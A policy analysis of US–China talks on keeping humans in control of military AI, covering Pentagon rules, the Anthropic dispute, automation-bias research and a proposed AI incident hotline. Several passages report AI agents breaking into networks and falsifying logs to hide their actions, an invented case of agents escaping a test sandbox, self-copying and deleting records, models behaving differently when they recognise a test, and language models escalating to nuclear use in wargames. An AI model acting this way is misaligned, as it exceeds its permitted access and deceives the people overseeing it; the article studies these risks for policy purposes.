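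It seems most likely that the presidents discussed keeping humans in charge and that neither objected, but this falls well short of an agreed rule. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting contains only a general sentence about AI, and the only American source for any promise is a television interview.

Bessent also made it harder to present the understanding as part of a wider partnership on AI. In May he had described outsiders as a danger to both countries, but in November he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He thought the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. The two governments could still keep a promise about military decisions while accusing each other over hacking, but they will find it harder to write the protocol he proposed in the spring.

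### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written text that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the first three of its four points, the countries commit to reforming the United Nations, plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and say that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made famous in 1985. They also promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons.

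The text does not mention AI, so the three largest nuclear powers met to discuss nuclear danger and wrote nothing about AI's role in it. The fourth point would have been an obvious place for the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Its absence does not show that Washington or Beijing has gone back on that sentence, because Russia was not part of the Lima statement and would have had to accept the addition. The text does cover the legal immunity of state officials, which is relevant to Putin because the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for his arrest.

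In the same interview, Bessent said the Shenzhen talks included a "very robust discussion" about "containing the growth of nuclear weapons", according to A News. In the declaration, the leaders promised talks on nuclear risks and on the spread of weapons to more countries, but included nothing about the growth of existing arsenals. China has long refused three-way talks with the US and Russia on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller than theirs. Bessent claimed only that there was a discussion, so he may well have been accurate, but someone who had heard only the interview would have expected more from the summit than the leaders put in writing.

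Even the written text carries little obligation. According to The Korea Times, Putin told reporters that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The leaders set no date for the nuclear dialogue. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

### The next meeting

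Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. The meeting will be their first chance since Shenzhen to put the military understanding into a text that both governments publish. A single sentence like the one from Lima would be enough, and would settle whether the understanding includes the word "major".

Trade may take up much of the meeting instead. The tariff truce of October 2025 was extended by two months and now expires in January. According to Africanews, the Chinese foreign ministry responded on 25 November to reports that Washington planned new tariffs on China and other countries. Chinese ministries have also objected to the November rule on renting chips.

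The table lists the main points that either side has announced since May, with the evidence for each as it stood in early December.

| Point | Who stated it | Is it in writing? | Did the other side confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | China in May, both governments in September | Yes, in each government's own text | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments in September | Yes, in each government's own text | Yes |
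| A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent in May | No | In part: Xi spoke of jointly preventing misuse, without mentioning a protocol |
| Using the name "super intelligence" | The White House and Trump in September | Yes, on the American side only | No: China "respects" the American wording |
| Keeping AI always under human control | Xi in September and November | Yes, in Chinese readouts | In part: Bessent described a narrower, military version |
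| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump in November | No | No: the Chinese account mentions neither |
| Human involvement in military decisions, or in major ones | Bessent on 20 November | No | No: the Chinese account has only the general principle |
| Nuclear war must never be fought | Trump, Xi and Putin in November | Yes, in a joint declaration that does not mention AI | Yes |

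## What would keeping a human involved in military decisions require?

Bessent's wording is too vague for an army to follow. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out after the interview that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as "major" and how much participation makes a person "involved". They would also have to say which of the many choices in an attack is the "decision".

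"Major" could refer to the size of an operation, the importance of its target or its likely consequences. An invasion is major in every sense. A single missile fired at a president's aircraft is a tiny operation that could start a war, and a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid may involve no troops. If the aim is to avoid an accidental war, consequences matter most, but they are the hardest to judge because the commander has to guess them beforehand.

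An attack also involves many decisions. Political leaders choose to use force, a commander approves an operation, and staff officers draw up a list of targets. Sensors then detect an object, a person or a program identifies it as a missile launcher rather than a lorry, and a weapon fires. Software can take over most of these steps while a human still decides whether to start the operation. Bessent's phrase "military decisions that SI makes" is also puzzling, because once a machine has made a decision, a human can do little more than veto it.

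### Degrees of involvement

Under the strictest arrangement, known as a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves each action. For example, a drone that finds a tank sends back a picture and waits for approval. This gives people the most control, but it needs a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and someone has to attend to every strike.

A person can also supervise a system that acts by itself and have the power to stop it. Soldiers often call this a human on the loop. How much protection it offers depends on how long the supervisor has to intervene. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 km from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. At three times that speed it arrives in about 28 seconds, and the supervisor needs some of that time to work out what is happening.

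The loosest arrangement is to set limits beforehand and then leave the system alone. A commander might allow a weapon to attack only radar vehicles, inside a certain valley, until dawn. The weapon needs no radio link, but without one the commander can't call it off if refugees enter the valley.

People often confuse the terms for these arrangements, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This definition covers both supervised weapons and those that work alone within preset limits. A government could therefore use autonomous weapons every day and still say that a human is always involved.

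### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, to test Bessent's three wordings.

A general approves an attack on the air defences in a 40 km strip of territory. Two hundred drones search the strip and strike whatever their software classifies as a missile launcher. The general chose the place, time and type of target, but nobody chose the individual vehicles.

A warship's crew could switch its missile defence to automatic. If the system then detected four fast objects, it would fire at them while an officer with a stop button watched. This would be ordinary self-defence if all four were missiles, but if one were an airliner, the ship might cause an international crisis without anyone on board having chosen to.

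An officer at headquarters receives a list of thirty targets from an AI system and has twenty seconds to accept it, which is two-thirds of a second per target. The officer accepts, and aircraft bomb all thirty.

| Invented case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomous AI in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones choose their own targets | Met only if setting limits counts as involvement | Met if the "action" is the whole attack, doubtful if it is each strike | Met |
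| Missile defence fires automatically | Met only if supervision counts as involvement | Met unless a single shot can be "major" | Met, since nobody launches an operation |
| Officer accepts a target list in twenty seconds | Met if a click counts as involvement | Met on the same condition | Met on the same condition |

A rule that requires only that a person take part can favour the weaker check. The officer with the list passes most easily, despite having had no time to judge anything. The general has more trouble with the table but may have spent days weighing the attack.

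A stricter reading of "involved" would require the person to understand what the machine proposes, have time to check it and be free to refuse. The officer with the list would then not meet the requirement under any of the wordings. Bessent's remarks are consistent with both readings.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations and must answer for them, but "cannot fully audit" them. If the list had thirty targets, the commander would have three seconds for each.

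### The American directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

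This standard does not require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, emphasised that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a person to approve each attack. The revision did not change that. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, American officials explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. By that standard, the general with the drones has probably exercised enough judgment.

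The directive does impose a demanding review. A new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also consider a legal review and how the weapon was tested against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

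Whether the drones need the senior review depends largely on how the general describes the target. A weapon is "semi-autonomous", and does not need the review, only if an operator has selected its individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The drones are semi-autonomous if the general sends them against one battery that scouts have already found, but they are autonomous and need the review if they may attack any launcher of a certain type in the strip.

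The ship's missile defence is autonomous too, but the directive exempts it. The exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against fast or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects, not people. It also covers supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover the officer's target list. If the Pentagon treats the program that writes the list as ordinary office software, nobody has to put it through a weapons review. The bombs count as semi-autonomous because an officer formally selected their targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. This would subject the list to review, along with a lot of harmless headquarters software.

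The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which is a large exception for talks that resumed in 2026 because of an AI model's ability to find software flaws.

### Nuclear weapons

American policy is stricter about nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This means people must act before a weapon is launched, and a machine may not proceed merely because nobody objected. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

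The Biden administration's own rule went further than the Lima statement. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, which the Lima statement left out. The guidance that accompanied NSM-25, Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024, turned this promise into a prohibition on AI uses that would remove the human.

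The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in June 2026. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it provides for may. A presidential memorandum also cannot repeal an act of Congress. Still, the most detailed public American rule on AI and nuclear decisions appears to have lapsed, less than two years after the United States told China in Lima that human control mattered. There is no sign that Trump meant to loosen control of nuclear weapons. He replaced the whole document because he thought it slowed the military's adoption of AI.

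### What changed in 2026

Trump's memorandum, signed on 5 June, also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that the short deadline would weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He asked how the new version would protect against an enemy who tricked a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack.

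The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner that week, treated the update as still to come. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the department's plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning a new version. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but not to tell the public. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide, but it could already be out of date.

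The memorandum hints at where policy is going. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This definition calls for supervision but does not require a person to approve each action beforehand.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts the present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational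 decisions", though "critical" is as open to interpretation as Bessent's "major". The statement and the new chapter are compatible if the statement describes only present practice.

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September is not yet a working headquarters. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and some of the spending powers Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

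Creating Autowarcom does not change the Pentagon's rules on human judgment, but it may increase the number of weapons they apply to. Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap drones, a lesson from Ukraine, where they account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. One operator can approve each strike by a handful of drones, but could hardly do so for a thousand.

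There is also some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its own tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions, and the department did not expect to fill the rest.

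### The dispute with Anthropic

In January, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons.

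On 27 February, the Pentagon rejected these limits. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and by late October was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Trump's June memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on.

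The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander cannot rely on a tool its maker might switch off during a battle, and that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the Pentagon's refusal to give a supplier a veto as a clear sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because the Pentagon could refuse a veto and still keep its own rules.

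The dispute does affect how firm those rules are. Under "any lawful use," the law sets the limit, and no US law bans autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits on such weapons that the Pentagon could not change alone. The Pentagon fought to remove that limit nine months before Bessent announced that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

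### Chinese policy

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its public policy consists mainly of papers written for diplomats, which set out principles without specifying who must approve what. In a position paper on military AI for a UN conference in December 2021, the Chinese government called for human control over weapons and urged major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 takes broadly the same position, and neither paper sets a minimum time for checking a target list.

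China has been more specific about which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable, listing five basic characteristics in papers for UN talks in 2018 and 2022. Such a weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. The papers allow for further characteristics, and outside analysts generally take them to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable.

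Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate killing and a machine that nobody can switch off endangers its own side. Adding a working stop command takes a weapon out of the category. In the 2022 paper, China classed even highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with the laws of war.

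The general's drones would fit this description as long as the general could recall them. If jamming cut the radio link, they would no longer fit it, but they would not fit the description of an unacceptable weapon either, because they attack only launchers. China's papers leave open how to treat weapons that fit neither description, which are likely to include many useful military drones.

American and Chinese policies therefore have similar results in the drone case, although their definitions differ. Both allow a general to approve an operation and let machines choose the individual targets. If the Shenzhen understanding requires no more human involvement than this, neither army has to change anything.

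### Faster command in the People's Liberation Army

Chinese military writers, like American ones, expect AI to speed up command. They call the coming form of war "intelligentized", and China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), found in her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so it can decide and act before its adversaries.

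The PLA may also want help for its officers. Its newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such complaints. Software that offers a plan within seconds must appeal to an army with this problem. But officers who struggle to judge a situation will also have trouble noticing when the software's assessment is wrong.

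China also has reasons for caution. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, which fits badly with machines that act without orders. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found defence experts who doubted that the PLA had the data, networks or trustworthy systems it would need. But published articles are an imperfect guide to what an army will do, and foreigners know little about the orders Chinese units receive.

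### Does a human check work?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simplified flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them to events. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid caught it 59% of the time, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

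A more recent experiment is closer to the situation of the officer with the list. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, and they became much less accurate as a result. The participants were not trained soldiers, and no army would buy a system that gives random advice. But the advice was random by design, and the experiment showed that people changed their minds even when the advice contained no information.

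Training may help, but the benefit may depend on how much officers learn. Michael Horowitz, who had led the Pentagon office in charge of revising Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. They reported in 2024 that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more likely to trust AI too much.

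War games test whether AI advice is any good. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated crises. In each game, one model played all eight countries for fourteen turns, choosing from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

A study with no human players cannot show whether people would have done better. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional US–China crisis to language models and to 214 national security experts playing in teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

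Newer models did not behave more cautiously in a study that Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

These results are weaker evidence about real crises than they look. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, faced no real consequences and may have responded as if the exercise were fiction. Companies have since replaced all of them with far more capable models, which may behave better or worse. Still, the games give armies good reason to test an AI adviser on the kind of crisis in which they plan to use it. Requiring a person's approval gives little protection against bad advice if that person tends to accept whatever the AI proposes.

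### People make mistakes too

People would still make errors if AI were kept out of military decisions. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. An alarm triggered by the mismatch between their reports and the computer's data might have saved the passengers.

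Automation already prevents some fatal mistakes. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Requiring human approval before it acts would defeat its purpose.

The F-16's task, however, is unusually clear. No one is trying to deceive the system, and engineers can test it thousands of times. Identifying an enemy is harder. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to react. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. Humans were in the loop, but they had little information beyond the system's own output.

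In September 1983, a warning system reported five incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radars had not confirmed any, so he correctly reported a false alarm. Officers can do the same only if they have a few minutes to think and a source of information other than the machine they are checking. Bessent mentioned neither in his account of Shenzhen.

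## What can the new AI dialogue and incident channel do?

The incident channel would carry messages about AI between the two governments, which could help an officer judge whether an alarm is false. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious at Woodside about wanting a "red phone for AI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

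### How far the channel has got

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters it would carry notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line". He said they would then work out protocols so that both could agree on the leading dangers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that his examples were hackers outside any government's control and "uncontrollable agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. This sequence is a little odd, since it sets up the line before the two governments agree on what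 it is for.

Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit that week, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report that VOA relayed. Until then, the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This has some value because Bessent and He know each other and can reach their presidents. But either man may be asleep or traveling when an incident happens, or may change jobs, and neither is likely to know what to do with a list of infected servers. In early December, it was unclear whether the channel had opened since.

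### What the governments have not published

The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what either side should do after one, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. They also do not specify what information a warning must contain or whether the other side has to reply.

Two incidents show why the trigger is hard to choose. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide their actions.

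VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes two views on which incidents the governments would report. Triolo said one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. That would cover a break-in at a Chinese ministry like the Australian one, even if the agents did no damage, but it could also produce a lot of warnings about trivial break-ins. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in as limited as the Australian one would fall below that threshold. Chan's threshold could also delay a warning until the damage was done, because in the first hour nobody knows whether the hospital will shut down.

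Governments also can only report incidents they know about. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. But that rule is aimed at damage to networks and data, so a company whose agent broke into someone else's network might argue that it didn't apply because the company's own network was unharmed. A California law that took effect in January 2026 does deal with advanced AI models. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but otherwise allows 15 days, which is far too slow for a hotline.

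Bessent also wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. He said OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Liability gives companies a reason to control their agents, but also to keep quiet about failures.

Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China has no close equivalent. Its AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is a network of research bodies and cannot give orders to companies or ministries.

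### An invented incident

Suppose an American company is testing whether its new model can find flaws in software. It believes it has cut the test computers off from the internet, but on a Friday morning in California the model's agents find a way online. They break into a cloud company in Guangdong because its computers are useful for their task, and copy themselves from machine to machine. By 3 a.m. on Saturday in China, some copies have reached the network of a regional power company, where they delete the records of their activity.

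A Chinese engineer there sees an intruder that came from American servers and is hiding its tracks. An army that wanted to black out the coast at the start of a war might begin in much the same way. If American warships happen to be exercising near Taiwan that weekend, the engineer's superiors may attack the servers or put forces on alert. American analysts would then see the alert on satellite images without knowing why it was called.

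In a useful warning, the United States would name the company and the model, and say that no government agency had ordered the intrusion. It would also list the internet addresses and files that Chinese engineers could use to recognise the agents, and say when the company would shut down its servers. The engineers could check some of this themselves. If the Americans announced a shutdown for 4 a.m. and traffic from those servers stopped then, their account would be more believable, but it wouldn't be proven, because a military hacker could stop at the same time. Copies already running on Chinese machines might continue after the shutdown.

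A warning is also fairly credible if it arrives before the power company has noticed anything, since an attacker would seldom want to reveal the operation. The same message sent after a blackout sounds like an excuse.

Washington might still say nothing. The company may not have told anyone, or officials may hope that it can clean up before China notices. The technical details could expose a software flaw that American intelligence agencies use. An admission could also lead to demands for compensation. Beijing would have similar reasons for silence if the agents were Chinese. Its leaders might also learn of the incident late, because local officials sometimes hold back bad news, as they did in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

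The recipient might not believe the warning either. On 8 September, The Straits Times reported, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. An official in Washington who had read the accusation would have trouble believing Beijing if it said a Chinese company had acted alone. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria and an agreed response, either government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

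### What earlier hotlines did

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their first hotline in 1963, after messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Washington took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that a telegraph company's messenger collected his urgent cables by bicycle. The hotline carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

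One of the hotline's early uses closely resembled an incident warning. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders would have had to guess why American warplanes were flying towards a war zone.

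Later agreements added details that the AI channel still lacks. Under a 1971 agreement, each side had to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The two navies agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and their officers met regularly to review what had gone wrong. From 1987 the two governments set up centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. These centres mostly exchange routine notices about weapons, so staff at each end know the equipment works before they need it in a crisis.

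In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message got through, but Russia admitted nothing. Governments can use a hotline to warn each other quickly, but having one doesn't make them more honest.

China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In several crises the Americans could not get an answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, President Bill Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but they did not speak for a week. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone with authority.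 Kurt Campbell, then Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room when the Americans tried it. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Beijing has also cut contacts to show displeasure. It suspended a hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

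Chinese officials have probably left calls unanswered partly because they cannot say much until the leadership has settled on a position. Some in Beijing also think that a hotline makes the crews of American ships and aircraft bolder near China's coast. That objection hardly applies to an AI agent released by accident, and a list of infected machines is useful to whoever receives it. But Washington said the Belgrade bombing was an accident too, and Jiang still did not take the call for a week.

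Calls have sometimes gone through. In October 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. American intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an attack.

The armed forces are rebuilding their own contacts. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November about dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The two sides have made slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

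No published source connects this work to the AI channel, which Bessent negotiated with a Chinese vice premier who handles trade. In the power company example, military officers might be watching the same intrusion, and a Treasury official who had an explanation would need a quick way to reach them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both countries' leaders quickly. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The naval meetings of the 1970s support this argument, because officers who had reviewed many small incidents together had some basis for judging a large one.

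### What the dialogue is supposed to discuss

The channel is part of a wider dialogue. Bessent described the dialogue's agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York non-profit. He expected an exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" as well as the one on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic. Bessent also warned in the speech against illusions about the two countries' differences, as Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported.

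Before releasing a model, a developer may give it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, such as breaking into an imitation bank, and record how far it gets. Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results misleading. Others may reach real computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed both problems as subjects for technical exchange, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He was particularly interested in how to build "sandboxes", the sealed computer systems in which developers run such tests.

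Sharing a better sandbox makes everyone safer and reveals little about a model's abilities. Test tasks are more sensitive, because a developer can use a good set of hacking problems to train a more dangerous model as well as to measure how dangerous a model is.

Bessent's phrase about human judgment is much vaguer. It could cover the military decisions he discussed ten days later, or a bank that lets software refuse loans.

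The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as reported in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026).

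### Did the November session take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they held one. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November and said officials were preparing it through the trade channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as due that month.

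Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may have counted their conversations there as part of it. On 19 November the Chinese commerce ministry mentioned a video meeting of the new trade council and plans for talks on agriculture, but no AI session, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The omission is only weak evidence that no session had taken place, because the ministry was answering a reporter's question about trade. According to the Taiwanese report, the two sides agreed in September only to hold a session before the end of the year. If so, a postponement to December would not mean that the talks had failed.

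### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange information, and suggest that the two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They would keep chip controls out of the talks. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts the safety measures it finds useful, whatever the other does. This requires little trust, because neither side depends on the other's promises. But if a safety measure means holding back a profitable model for six months, a company may refuse unless its foreign rivals do the same.

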